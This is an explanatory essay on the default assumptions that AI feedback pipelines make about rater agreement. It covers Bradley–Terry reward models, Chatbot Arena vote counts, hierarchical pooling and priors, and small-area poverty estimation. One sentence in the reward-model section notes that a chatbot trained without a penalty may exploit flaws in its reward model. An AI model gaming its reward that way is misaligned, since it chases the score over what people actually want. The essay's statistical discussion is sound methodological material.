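# Should feedback pipelines presume that people agree, or that they differ, until shown otherwise?

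## What a default about agreement is, and why a pipeline cannot avoid one

Developers train AI chatbots partly on judgments from people, called raters. Raters read two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and the developers use those picks to adjust the chatbot. This is one form of value learning, which means inferring from people's judgments or behaviour what they want or think is right, so that an AI system can act on it. A feedback pipeline is the series of steps from collecting judgments to producing the trained model. Every pipeline serves some people on whom it has little or no data. Its default is the built-in assumption about differences between people that applies when the data do not settle the matter.

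Suppose a thousand people each compare three pairs of answers, and every pair sets a short answer against a long one. The short answer wins 70% of the 3,000 judgments, but one person, Ana, picks the long answer all three times. The system's builder must then decide how to score a new long answer for Ana. If people mostly want the same thing, her picks were chance and the long answer should score low. If people differ, she may like detail, and it should score high. Her judgments are consistent with both explanations. Someone who always prefers long answers would pick them all three times, but so would about 27 of a thousand people who each had a 30% chance of picking the long answer in any comparison (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027).

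### From rater to reward model

The builder first hires raters or opens a website to the public. The raters label answers by choosing between two. If several raters judge the same item, the builder combines their labels, often by taking the majority. The builder then trains a reward model on these human judgments to score outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual construction, in which the builder takes a language model already trained on a large body of text and replaces its final layer with one that outputs a single number. Finally, the builder trains the chatbot to produce answers that get high numbers, with a penalty for drifting far from its earlier behaviour, because without the penalty it may exploit flaws in the reward model.

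Raters supply choices and the reward model has to produce scores, so the builder needs a rule that connects the two. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula giving the chance that one option is preferred to another from the difference between their scores. With r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same question, it reads:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

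If the short answer scores 2.85 and the long one 2.00, the difference is 0.85 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−0.85), or about 0.70. Scores of 0.85 and 0 would give the same result. Comparisons therefore determine only the gaps between scores, not their absolute level, as Liu and colleagues point out. To fit the model, the builder looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For the thousand raters above, that is a gap of 0.85 in favour of the short answer.

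The score r depends only on the question and the answer, not on who the rater is. Ana therefore gets the same gap of 0.85 as everyone else, and her three contrary picks count as noise. A builder who fits this formula to everyone's judgments has chosen a default, even if nobody on the team discussed it.

Earlier steps can build in the same default. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) observes that builders commonly train reward models to predict the majority label and drop or downweight the items on which raters disagree most. Much of the evidence that people differ may therefore be gone before anyone fits the reward model, and the resulting score doesn't show whether raters disagreed.

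### Complete, no and partial pooling

Statisticians have names for the builder's options. Complete pooling treats all judgments as if they came from one person and counts their differences as noise. No pooling estimates each person or group from its own judgments alone. Partial pooling estimates each person or group as a weighted average of its own judgments and the overall average.

Complete pooling gives a 30% chance that Ana will prefer the next long answer. No pooling gives 100%, and an infinite score gap in Bradley–Terry terms, because she has never picked a short answer. Partial pooling gives an estimate between the two. If her own record gets a fifth of the weight and the crowd's average gets the rest, the estimate is 44%. The right weight depends on how much people differ and how noisy a record of three judgments is.

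The statistics textbook *Bayes Rules!*, in *Chapter 15 Hierarchical Models are Exciting*, illustrates the trade-offs with 252 finishing times from 36 people in their fifties and sixties who ran the same ten-mile race in several years. Complete pooling, which combines all 252 times, estimates that runners slow down by only 0.27 minutes a year, with so much uncertainty that the true figure could be zero. Nearly all of the 36 slowed down faster than that, but the large differences in speed between runners hid it. No pooling fits a model to each runner alone. One runner happened to get faster over five recorded races, so that runner's model predicts a further improvement, to under 75 minutes at age 62. The other 35 runners' results make this hard to believe, and *Bayes Rules!* suggests that a time between 75 and 85 minutes is more reasonable. No pooling also cannot make a prediction for a newcomer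 with no recorded races.

No pooling makes an assumption about how much people differ, even though it estimates each person's values from their own data alone. A case study from Stan, a programming language for statistical models, shows that complete pooling sets the between-person variance τ², which is how much people's true values differ from one another, to zero, while no pooling sets it to infinity. Gelman and Hill make the same point about the wider family of regression models in *Data Analysis Using Regression and Multilevel/Hierarchical Models*. A builder who scores Ana only from her own three picks has assumed that the tastes of 999 other people carry no information about hers, which is a strong claim and probably false.

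### Why sparse data force a default

With thousands of judgments from Ana, the choice of default would hardly matter, because they would outweigh any reasonable starting assumption. Public feedback data rarely include that many judgments from one person. Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that 90,051 people had cast 243,329 votes as of 21 January 2024. That is about 2.7 votes each, while the 50 models then on the site made 1,225 possible pairs. The leaderboard gave each model a single Bradley–Terry score for all raters.

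The total number of votes has grown much faster than the number per rater. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed a later public log, running from May 2023 to August 2024, with 1,795,852 votes from 491,867 voter identifiers, or about 3.7 each. The identifiers come from network addresses, so they match people only roughly. The log has seven times as many votes as in January 2024, but the average per rater rose by only one. Even that average overstates what a typical rater contributed, since the most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes on the pairs of unchanging models the paper studied.

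The site, formerly LMArena, has been called Arena since January 2026. In June 2026, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, wrote in *$100M in eight months* that it had more than 82 million votes in total and over 10 million visitors a month. Angelopoulos does not say how many people voted, and visitors don't have to vote, so we can't calculate the current number of votes per person from these figures.

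Chiang and colleagues compute their margins of error with a method that stays valid when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. These margins narrow as votes come in, whether or not the raters agree. A narrow margin around a model's score therefore means that the site has a precise estimate of the crowd's overall preference, but it isn't evidence that individual raters share that preference.

Some pipelines have extensive records on each rater. Chiang and colleagues list, for comparison, a dataset of 338,704 conversations that the AI company Anthropic collected from 143 people, an average of nearly 2,400 each. A builder could estimate each person's preferences well from that person's data alone. But the chatbot will also serve people outside the 143, and on their first day it has no judgments from them. The builder can have it ask newcomers what they like, which helps, but it still has to answer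 somehow before they reply. More data per rater reduces the range of cases that the default decides, but the default still applies to each new user at first.

### Modelling, weighing and deploying

Arguments about whether AI should treat people as alike often treat three decisions as one: modelling (whether to represent people's preferences as the same or different), weighing (how to trade one person's preferences against another's when they conflict), and deploying (whether to run one system for everybody or several). A default about agreement is a modelling decision and leaves the other two open.

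A different way of weighing preferences can reverse a result even when the model of those preferences stays the same. Suppose the builder knows the preferences of another thousand people perfectly. Seven hundred prefer the short answer by a score gap of 1, and 300 prefer the long one by a gap of 3. The short answer wins by head count, but the long answer wins by average strength of preference, because 0.7 × 1 is less than 0.3 × 3. If the builder collects one vote from each person and fits a single Bradley–Terry model, the short answer wins, because the first group picks it 73% of the time and the second 5%, or about 53% overall. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, attribute this kind of reversal to the curve in the formula. As a preference gets stronger, the probability of choosing the preferred answer levels off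 near 100%, so votes understate strong preferences. By fitting a single model, the builder has chosen a way of weighing people's preferences, perhaps without noticing.

Averaging strengths of preference requires that a gap of 3 in one person mean three times as much as a gap of 1 in another. The Bradley–Terry model infers strength from consistency, so it treats a rater who picks the long answer 95% of the time as caring more than one who picks it 73% of the time. A careless rater with strong views would therefore appear to have weak ones. Aiyer and Shao avoid this problem by assuming that every rater has the same known level of noise.

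Their method also shows that a builder can model people as different and still end up with one system. They allow each rater a separate set of preferences over models and tasks, and assume nothing about how one rater's preferences relate to another's. They then average the estimates across raters into a single ranking. A chatbot builder could likewise estimate a thousand people's preferences separately, choose a rule for weighing them, and train one chatbot on the result. Conversely, a company might run separate chatbots in ten countries and train all ten on the same pooled scores.

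So reasons for running a single chatbot, such as cost, don't justify modeling its users as identical. Evidence that people differ also doesn't oblige anyone to build a chatbot for each person.

### What "until shown otherwise" requires

A builder who presumes that people agree, or that they differ, until shown otherwise commits to revising that assumption given the right evidence. This requires a starting assumption, a standard of evidence, and data that could meet the standard. Builders who fit a single reward model usually supply only the starting assumption.

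Whether a rater counts as different can depend on the standard used. Chiang and colleagues' test for anomalous accounts on Chatbot Arena starts from the assumption that a new rater votes like the crowd. It compares each of the rater's votes with earlier votes on the same pair of models, calculates how often the crowd produced a vote at least as extreme, and combines those figures using Fisher's method. Three votes like Ana's, each for an option that 30% of earlier raters chose, give a combined figure of about 0.30, which is not unusual. A builder could instead calculate how often an average rater would pick the long answer three times running. That figure is 0.027, below the customary threshold of 0.05, so Ana would count as different. So would about 26 others if all thousand raters were actually alike. Even when a rater counts as different, votes alone cannot show whether they are a sincere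 person with unusual taste or someone trying to manipulate the leaderboard.

Data that can meet the standard are harder to get. Suppose that in one version of the thousand raters, everyone has the same 30% chance of picking the long answer, and in another, 300 people always pick it and 700 never do. With one judgment per person, both versions produce about 300 votes for the long answer, so a builder could not tell them apart under any standard of evidence. With three judgments each, about 27 people in the first version pick the long answer every time, compared with 300 in the second. A builder could then use the whole crowd's judgments to reject agreement with confidence, but would still be unsure about Ana in particular. For some kinds of data, it has been proved that no number of additional raters can make up for a lack of repeated judgments from each person.

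Repeated questions have to be of the right kind, because raters can answer consistently for reasons other than taste. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend giving raters the same item again in a later session, rewording equivalent items and shuffling the order of the options. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Some raters have no settled view, so a builder who treated every disagreement in such data as a difference in values would also have been wrong.

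Arena's public log has few repeat votes, even of the simplest kind. Chen and colleagues could use only 11,642 of the 1,260,967 votes on pairs of unchanging models (under 1%) to compare the same identifier's votes on the same pair more than a month apart. Those 11,642 votes came from 1,292 of the log's nearly half a million identifiers.

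## Partial pooling: how a statistical model sets the burden of proof

Partial pooling gave Ana a 44% chance of preferring the next long answer, assuming that her own record deserved a fifth of the weight. A statistical model calculates that weight from the sampling variance V, which measures how uncertain her own average is, and the between-person variance τ² (or between-group variance, if the builder estimates groups rather than individuals). The builder can usually work out V from the data, but sparse data provide much less information about τ², so the builder often has to supplement them with an assumption.

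### The weight on a group's own data

Suppose raters score a chatbot's answers from 0 to 100 and the overall mean is 50. Four ratings from one group average 80. Ratings within a group have a standard deviation of 20, so the sampling variance of the group's average is V = 20²/4 = 100, which gives a typical error of 10 points. The builder wants to estimate θ, the average the group would give after unlimited ratings.

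The usual model assumes that the observed average varies around θ along a normal (bell-shaped) curve with variance V, and that the true means of different groups vary around 50 along another normal curve with variance τ². A candidate value of θ loses plausibility as it moves away from the group's data, and also as it moves away from the overall mean. The most plausible value minimises the sum of two penalties:

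(80 − θ)²/V + (θ − 50)²/τ²

At the minimum the two pulls balance, so (80 − θ)/V = (θ − 50)/τ². Solving for θ gives:

θ = 50 + w × (80 − 50), where w = τ²/(τ² + V)

The group's own data get weight w, and the overall mean gets the rest. The table shows the estimate for four values of τ², and how many ratings the group would need for its own data to make up half or nine-tenths of the estimate.

| τ² | Weight on own data | Estimate | Ratings for half the weight | Ratings for 90% of the weight |
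|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 65 | 4 | 36 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 56 | 16 | 144 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 51 | 100 | 900 |
| 0 | 0 | 50 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

All four rows use the same ratings, so the model's assumption about τ² sets the burden of proof. With τ² at 25, a group needs four times as many ratings to show that it differs as it would with τ² at 100. With τ² at 0, no number of ratings is enough. The model then returns 50 even when the group's average is 80, which is three standard errors above 50. Chance alone would produce an average that high about once in 700 tries.

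Giving Ana's own data a fifth of the weight also implies a value of τ². That weight is roughly right if people's chances of picking the long answer vary with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points.

For a group with no ratings, w is zero and the estimate is 50 whatever τ² is, so the choice of τ² affects only the stated uncertainty. If τ² is 100, about 95% of groups have true means between 30 and 70. If τ² is 25, the range is 40 to 60, and if τ² is 0, the model gives 50 with no uncertainty.

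V matters as much as τ², and V differs between groups when some supply more data than others. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) estimated how common toxoplasmosis was in 36 cities in El Salvador, using blood samples from 5,171 people. The city with the highest raw figure had 29% more cases than its age profile predicted, but with a standard error of 30 percentage points. Partial pooling cut this excess to 3.5% and moved the city from first place to twelfth. The next city had an excess of 21% with a standard error of only 4 percentage points, and partial pooling reduced its excess only to 19%.

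A model pulls the groups with the least data furthest towards the average, and those groups also have little influence on that average. Fairall and Glinnan (2026), in *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, derive the same weight for a model that also estimates the common mean, and show that groups with noisier data count for less in that mean. The estimate for a small minority of raters could therefore end up close to the majority's view, even though those raters barely influenced the average. Fairall and Glinnan treat the strength of pooling as the researcher's choice, and recommend reporting how the results change as it varies.

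### Estimating τ² when there are few groups

A builder can try to estimate τ² from the data. The observed averages of different groups vary because of both real differences and sampling error, so their variance should be about τ² + V. Subtracting V leaves an estimate of τ². But with few groups, the observed variance is very uncertain, and the subtraction can give a negative number. Since a variance can't be negative, analysts usually report zero in that case.

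The standard example is a set of experiments in eight American schools, each of which tested a coaching programme for the SAT, a college admissions test then scored from 200 to 800. The estimated gains ran from −3 to 28 points, with standard errors between 9 and 18. The eight estimates have a variance of about 109, while sampling error alone would produce about 166. Subtracting the second from the first gives −57, and because a variance can't be negative, the variance in true gains between schools is estimated as zero. The model therefore gives every school the same estimate of 7.7 points, the average weighted by precision.

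Other values of τ, the standard deviation of the true effects, fit these data nearly as well. *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) found that the data support a range of values below 20 points, with slight support for higher ones. The estimate for the best school is 7.7 if τ is zero, about 14 if τ is 10, and about 21 if τ is 20. A builder who relies only on the estimate of zero for τ gets complete pooling and doesn't see that other plausible values would give different results.

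Zeros of this kind are common. With eight groups and V = 100, as in the ratings example, the subtraction gives zero or less 57% of the time if the groups' true means are identical, and 41% of the time if they differ with a standard deviation of 5 points. A zero is therefore only weak evidence that the groups agree.

### Priors on τ² and the defaults they encode

In Bayesian statistics, an analyst can specify how plausible each value of τ is before seeing the data, using a prior distribution, or prior. The model combines the prior with the data to produce a posterior distribution, which gives the updated plausibility of each value. Any reasonable prior gives much the same answer when there are hundreds of well-measured groups, but the choice of prior can determine the answer when there are only eight or three.

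Some priors that look neutral determine the result whatever the data show. One spreads plausibility evenly over the logarithm of τ, so that the range from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as much as the range from 1 to 10. There are infinitely many such ranges between 1 and zero, so this prior puts infinite weight near zero. Gelman points out that the data can make a τ of zero unlikely but never impossible, so that weight remains and the groups are always estimated to be identical. Spreading plausibility evenly over τ itself avoids this problem, but with only one or two groups it leads to an infinite τ and no pooling, again regardless of the data.

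Programmers of early Bayesian software often used a third option, the inverse-gamma family, because it made the computations easy. When Gelman applied one version of it to the eight schools, nearly all of the posterior for τ fell between 0.5 and 5 points. This posterior closely matched the prior, so the data had contributed little.

Gelman recommends the even spread over τ when there are at least about five groups, and a "weakly informative" prior when there are fewer. Such a prior deliberately contains less information than the analyst has, but enough to exclude absurd results. Gelman tested one on three of the eight schools. The even spread gave a posterior with a very long tail of unreasonably high values, so the model would have pooled too little. A half-Cauchy prior, which peaks at zero and declines slowly, removed most of the tail. Gelman set its scale at 25 points, a little above the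 standard deviation he expected among the schools' true effects. In *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, Polson and Scott (2012) also argue for making the half-Cauchy the default instead of the inverse-gamma.

A weakly informative prior can still favour difference over agreement. For example, a half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 25 gives even odds that τ exceeds 25. When τ is 25, the estimate for a school whose result has a standard error of 15 puts 74% of its weight on that school's own data. Favouring difference in this way does little harm if the data are good enough to correct it.

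Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues (2013), in *A Nondegenerate Penalized Likelihood Estimator for Variance Parameters in Multilevel Models*, lean further that way. Their method is for analysts who want a single best value of τ rather than a whole distribution, and who find it implausible that groups are exactly alike. It adds the logarithm of τ to the usual measure of fit. Because the logarithm falls without limit as τ approaches zero, the best value can never be zero. When the data alone would give zero, the method gives a value about one standard error above zero, which is still compatible with the data. For the eight schools, τ comes out at about 6.3 points, and the best school's estimate rises from 7.7 to about 11. The penalty's effect disappears as the number of groups grows.

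Simpson, Rue and colleagues (2014), in *Penalising model component complexity*, start from agreement. Each part of a model has a "base model", its simplest version. When the part describes differences between groups, the base model has none. Their first principle puts the burden of proof on the more complicated model, and an analyst should keep to the simpler one "until there is enough support" for the other. They measure how much information an analyst would lose by using the base model instead of the more flexible one, convert this into a distance, and let plausibility fall at a constant rate as the distance grows. For differences between groups the distance is proportional to τ, so the prior is an exponential curve that is highest at τ = 0.

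The analyst sets the steepness of the curve by choosing an upper value U and the probability α that τ exceeds it. The rate of decline is then −ln(α)/U. With U = 25 and α = 0.01, the prior gives even odds that τ exceeds 3.8. At that value of τ, the estimate from a school with a standard error of 15 gets only 6% of the weight. Raising α to 0.5 moves the even-odds point to 25, the same as with Gelman's half-Cauchy. Builders who use this kind of prior still have to decide how heavy the burden of proof should be, but they have to state their choice as two numbers that others can dispute.

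A more literal version, called a spike-and-slab prior, puts a lump of probability on exact agreement and spreads the rest over possible differences. In the ratings example, suppose the group either agrees with everyone else or comes from a population with τ² = 100. If the builder gives agreement a prior probability of 50%, the group's average of 80 leads to an estimate of 63. At 90% the estimate is 56, and at 99% it is 51. Simpson and colleagues prefer their continuous curve largely because spike-and-slab priors are hard to compute with when a model has many parts.

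The two approaches conflict. Simpson and colleagues say that a prior "forces overfitting" if it gives zero plausibility to the base model, because the analyst then can't tell whether the data or the prior produced the differences in the results. The penalty that Chung and colleagues recommend does give zero plausibility to τ = 0. Part of the conflict comes from how much of the posterior distribution the analyst keeps. An analyst who keeps all of it can let it peak at zero and still average over larger values, but one who keeps only the peak would then get complete pooling. *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), a post on Gelman's website, recommends priors that avoid zero when only the peak is kept. Among ordinary priors, it now favours a half-normal curve with a scale of 1, which falls off much faster than the half-Cauchy. Falling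 off that fast is a disadvantage if the scale is too small. In experiments by Simpson and colleagues, curves with normal tails performed badly when the true differences were moderate, while those with exponential and half-Cauchy tails did about equally well.

Statisticians still disagree about whether "no difference" deserves its special status. Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Some comments about "Penalising model component complexity"*, object that "base model" and "overfitting prior" are conceptual rather than mathematical notions. Simpson and colleagues' own examples support the objection. For a quantity that changes over time, they accept either "each moment is unrelated to the last" or "nothing ever changes" as the base model, depending on the application. A later extension, *Wasserstein complexity penalization priors* (2023), changes the measure of distance but keeps zero variation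 between groups as the simplest case. Once somebody has chosen agreement as the base model, mathematics can determine how quickly plausibility should fall with distance from it. For people's values, that choice needs a substantive reason, such as past evidence that people rarely differ on that kind of question.

| How the builder sets τ | Typical result with few groups | Default it encodes |
|---|---|---|
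| Best-fitting value, no prior | Often exactly zero | Agreement, usually unintended |
| Even spread over log τ | Zero, whatever the data | Agreement that no data can overturn |
| Even spread over τ | Too high with three groups, infinite with one or two | Difference |
| Half-Cauchy with a large scale | A wide range, without absurdly high values | Mild presumption of difference |
| Penalty of Chung and colleagues | About one standard error above zero, if the data alone give zero | Some difference, always |
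| Prior of Simpson and colleagues | Close to zero, unless α is large | Agreement, with a burden that the analyst chooses |

### Exchangeability: who counts as part of the same crowd

The formula pulls every group's estimate towards the same overall mean. This is justified if the groups are exchangeable, which means that swapping their labels would not change what the analyst expects of them. Exchangeable groups may differ a great deal, but before seeing the data, the analyst has no information about which will be high and which low.

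*BDA3 Chapter 5 Exercise 6*, a worked exercise from the textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis*, uses the divorce rates of eight American states, including Nevada. The reader doesn't know which rate belongs to which state. A reader familiar with the country would expect Nevada's rate to be unusually high but can't tell which one it is, so the eight rates are exchangeable. If the reader then learns that the last rate is Nevada's, the rates are no longer exchangeable, and pulling Nevada's estimate towards the other seven would ignore what the reader knows about the state.

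Ignoring a difference between groups can cause large errors. Suppose 900 laypeople and 100 nurses each give four ratings to detailed medical answers, with V = 100 as before. Laypeople's true means centre on 50 and nurses' on 80, and within each profession τ² is 25. A builder who ignores profession finds an overall mean of 53 and a τ² of 106, because the gap between the professions now counts as ordinary variation between people. Each person's own ratings then get a weight of 0.51. A nurse whose ratings average 80 gets an estimate of 67, which is 13 points too low for a typical nurse. A layperson whose ratings average 80, probably by luck, also gets 67. A model with a separate mean for each profession would give the nurse 80 and the layperson 56.

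The single pool therefore overrides what nurses have in common and treats too much of the noise in laypeople's ratings as real differences. Recruiting ten times as many raters in the same proportions would not shrink the 13-point error. The estimates for nurses would be even worse if nurses were rarer. If they made up 1% of raters, a nurse whose ratings average 80 would get an estimate of about 58.

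The builder can fix this by assuming exchangeability only among people about whom they know the same things, either by giving each known subgroup its own mean or by adding characteristics such as profession to the model as predictors. Gelman notes that the same reasoning about priors on τ extends to models with predictors. Both approaches require records of who the raters are. A builder who never collected them can defend treating everyone as exchangeable, since there is no information to ignore, but the information is missing because of an earlier decision about what to record.

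### The baseball study

Efron and Morris tested partial pooling by using the batting averages (hits per at-bat) of 18 major league baseball players over their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict each player's average over the rest of the season. After a transformation that gave every player nearly the same sampling variance, they estimated the weight on a player's own record at 0.21. This moved each player's early average about four-fifths of the way toward the group's average.

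The total squared error was 17.56 for the raw averages and 5.01 for the partially pooled ones. Partial pooling came closer for 15 of the 18 players. The table shows four of the players.

| Player | First 45 at-bats | Partially pooled estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| E. Rodriguez | .222 | .254 | .226 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |

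Roberto Clemente was one of the three players for whom pooling did worse, though only just. His raw average was .054 too high, and the pooled estimate was .056 too low. Efron and Morris knew from earlier seasons that he was an exceptional hitter, and they included him on purpose to make the test harder for their method. Like Nevada among the states, he was not exchangeable with the other 17. Thurman Munson's average looked as unusually low as Clemente's looked high, but pooling improved Munson's estimate a good deal. Nobody could have told from 45 at-bats which of the two would go on being unusual, but they could have told from Clemente's earlier seasons.

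Part of this result is mathematically guaranteed. With normal errors of known size and enough groups (three if the analyst fixes the value to pool towards, four if it is estimated from the data), estimators of this type have a lower expected total squared error than the raw averages, whatever the true values are. The guarantee doesn't extend to any single group. Efron and Morris found that, with 18 players, the expected squared error for one player could be up to 4.60 times that of the raw average. This is an excellent trade-off for a forecaster who cares about the total, but those who run a pipeline that learns people's values may have to justify it to the individuals whose estimates it makes worse.

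Efron and Morris also tried limiting how far pooling could move any estimate from the raw figure. A loose limit raised Clemente's estimate to .334 and reduced the total error further. A tighter limit raised it to .351, close to the truth, but made the total error higher than with no limit. Both limits made the prediction for Munson worse. The limit takes effect whenever a record is unusual enough, whether the player is truly exceptional or was just lucky or unlucky.

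### Testing for a difference before allowing one

Outside Bayesian statistics, "until shown otherwise" can be read more simply: the builder tests whether the groups differ, pools them completely if the test doesn't reject agreement, and estimates them separately if it does. This is the most literal version of the burden of proof, with the customary 5% threshold as the standard of evidence.

One defect is that the estimate jumps at the threshold. In the ratings example, with an overall mean of 50 and V = 100, the test rejects agreement for any average above 69.6. A group that averages 69 gets an estimate of 50, and a group that averages 70 gets 70. Partial pooling with τ² = 100 would give them 59.5 and 60.

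The test also has low power, so it often misses real differences. The usual test for several groups divides each group's squared distance from the common mean by that group's sampling variance, adds up the results, and compares the total with what chance would produce. With eight groups, V = 100 and true means that differ with a standard deviation of 5 points, it rejects agreement only 13% of the time. The other 87% of the time, the builder would pool completely and record that no difference had been found. Reaching 80% power would take about 240 groups. On the eight schools, the p-value is about 0.70, so the builder would assign 7.7 points to every school, even though true effects that vary by 10 points would also fit the data.

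Medical researchers have long faced this problem when combining trials of the same treatment in a meta-analysis. They must choose between a fixed-effect model, which usually assumes that every trial estimates the same true effect, and a random-effects model, which allows the effects to differ with variance τ². Cochrane publishes systematic reviews of health research, and in its handbook, Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) say in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* that researchers should never base this choice on a test for heterogeneity, meaning differences between the trials' true effects. JBI, which also issues guidance on evidence reviews, gives the same advice and urges great caution with the test when there are fewer than 20 studies.

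Deeks and colleagues warn that the test has low power when studies are small or few, so a non-significant result is no evidence that effects are the same. Some analysts therefore use a threshold of 0.10 instead of 0.05, but in the example with eight groups, that raises the power only from 13% to 21%. Deeks and colleagues also report a more basic argument that because trials always differ in their patients and methods, their effects surely differ somewhat, and the test can show only whether there were enough data to detect the difference. On this view, analysts should choose a model based on what they have reason to expect. Deeks and colleagues don't reject fixed-effect models outright, and they note that some statisticians defend them as a summary of the studies at hand.

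They recommend looking at the size of the variation instead. One common measure, I², is the share of the variability in results that comes from real differences rather than chance. The handbook's formula is τ²/(τ² + V), where V is the typical sampling variance of a study. This is the same as the partial-pooling weight, so an I² of 20% means that a typical group's own data should get a fifth of the weight. A builder can use I² directly as the weight, without deciding whether the groups are "same" or "different". With few groups, I² is as uncertain as τ², so the prior still matters.

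Feedback pipelines may have thousands of raters where a meta-analysis has a dozen trials, which creates the opposite problem. Deeks and colleagues note that the test can detect differences too small to matter when there are many studies. With 10,000 raters who each give four ratings, it would detect a standard deviation of just 2 points between people almost nine times in ten. A builder who responded by estimating each person separately would give that person's four ratings all of the weight, when they should get about 4%.

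## Small-area estimation: how official statistics handle groups with little data

Government statisticians often have to publish figures for places where they interviewed very few people. The American Community Survey samples more than three million US addresses a year, but in most counties it reaches too few households to measure poverty reliably. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Estimation Strategy*, one-year figures from the survey alone are mainly available for counties with more than 65,000 people, about 26% of all counties. Federal agencies use poverty figures to distribute money, so they need them for smaller counties too.

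Small-area estimation is the branch of statistics that produces figures for groups with little data. *New Important Developments in Small Area Estimation* (Pfeffermann, 2013) points out that the word "small" is misleading, because the problem is the size of the sample, not the size of the area. An "area" can also be a social group or a type of industry, so a group of raters who have given few judgments would count as one.

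### Direct, synthetic and composite estimators

A direct estimator uses only the sample from the area itself. It is right on average, but with 20 respondents it varies a lot from one sample to the next.

A synthetic estimator applies figures from a larger region to a small area within it. Ghosh (2019), in *Small Area Estimation*, describes an early use on county unemployment. Statisticians took the unemployment rate for each type of worker across a whole region and averaged those rates, weighting each by that type's share of the county's workforce. If 40% of a county's workforce is under 30, and regional unemployment is 10% for workers under 30 and 4% for the rest, the county's synthetic estimate is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4%. The method needs no interviews about unemployment in the county, and its sampling error is small because the rates come from the whole region. But if the county's main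 factory has just closed, the estimate will be too low, however large the regional survey. *Small Area Estimation of Health Outcomes* (2020) notes that the risk of large bias makes synthetic estimators unpopular.

A composite estimator is a weighted average of the direct and synthetic estimators. The best weight depends on how biased the synthetic estimate is for that particular area, and Pfeffermann says this bias is usually impossible to assess accurately. So statisticians commonly give the area's own data more weight when its sample is larger.

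| Estimator | Data | Pooling | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The area's own sample | None | Large chance errors |
| Synthetic | The wider region's sample and the area's known characteristics | Complete, among people or places with the same characteristics | Bias where the area is unusual |
| Composite | Both | Partial | Some of each |

Synthetic estimation is a milder form of complete pooling than giving Ana the same score as everybody else. Two counties get different estimates only when their workforces differ.

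### The Fay–Herriot model

Robert Fay and Roger Herriot of the Census Bureau published a model in 1979 that calculates the weight for a composite estimator. *Fully Bayesian Benchmarking for Small Area Models with Count Data* (2026) still counts it among the principal models in the field. It has two parts:

survey figure = true value + sampling error (with variance V)

true value = prediction from known characteristics + area effect (with variance τ²)

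The area effect is whatever makes an area differ from others with the same characteristics. The resulting estimate is:

estimate = prediction + w × (survey figure − prediction), where w = τ²/(τ² + V)

This is the same partial-pooling weight as before. *Simulation-based Calibration of Uncertainty Intervals under Approximate Bayesian Estimation* (2024) applies the model to monthly US employment figures and notes that it has the same form as the model for the eight schools. With predictors, each area's estimate moves towards its own prediction instead of one grand mean, and τ² covers only the variation that the predictors leave unexplained.

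Suppose a survey puts poverty at 30% in each of two counties, with V = 25 for both. True county rates vary around an average of 15%, with τ² = 25. Pooling towards the average gives both counties 22.5%. The statistician then adds tax and benefit records, which predict 28% for the first county and 14% for the second. True rates vary less around these predictions than around the average, so τ² falls to 4 and the weight on the survey figure falls from 0.50 to 0.14. The estimates become 28.3% and 16.2%.

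The first county's records support its survey figure, so its estimate hardly moves. The second county's estimate falls sharply. This is usually right, because a survey figure so far above the prediction is more likely to be a sampling accident. But if the county really does have 30% poverty, for reasons the records miss, the better model does worse there than the crude one. The survey would need about six times as many respondents in that county for its own data to get half the weight. Good predictors reduce the total error, but they also mean that an area that differs from its prediction needs more survey data before its estimate reflects the difference.

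Fay and Herriot built the model to estimate income per person in US places with fewer than 1,000 people. *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (2012) lists their predictors as the income of the surrounding county, tax returns, and housing data from the census. The combined estimates had a smaller average error than either the sample figures or the county averages, and the Census Bureau adopted the method.

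### Poverty in counties and school districts

The U.S. Census Bureau now uses the same approach to estimate poverty in all 3,141 counties or equivalents each year. Its *2010 - 2024 County-Level Estimation Details* lists five predictors for the total number of people in poverty: tax exemptions on returns with incomes below the poverty line, recipients of food assistance, population, total tax exemptions, and the number in poverty according to the 2000 census. A regression on these predictors gives each county a predicted number, which the Bureau averages with the county's survey figure using the Fay–Herriot weights.

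Some counties have no poor people in their survey sample. The model uses logarithms, and zero has no logarithm, so the Bureau bases its published estimates for these counties on the prediction alone. A sample with no poor people is some evidence that a county has little poverty, but the method treats it the same as having no sample.

School districts have even less data. Most have fewer than 2,000 school-age children, according to *Research and Development for Methods of Estimating Poverty for School-Age Children*, and the survey found no poverty in more than a quarter of them. The Bureau has too little data to fit a Fay–Herriot model at that level, so it uses a synthetic method that starts from the county's child poverty rate and adjusts it with tax records. If the county's rate is 20%, and a district has 10% of the county's child exemptions but 15% of those on poor households' returns,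 its estimated rate is 20% × 15/10 = 30%. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *2010 - 2024 Overview of School District Estimates*, the Department of Education uses these figures to distribute Title I grants, which support the schooling of poor children. A district whose poor families file fewer tax returns than poor families elsewhere in the county could therefore lose money, and its own survey responses would do little to correct the error.

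The Bureau thus relies more on its default where it has less data. Estimates for large counties stay close to the counties' own figures, those for small counties move towards a prediction, and each school district gets a share of its county's estimate. The Bureau can defend this because tax records cover nearly every district and measure something close to poverty.

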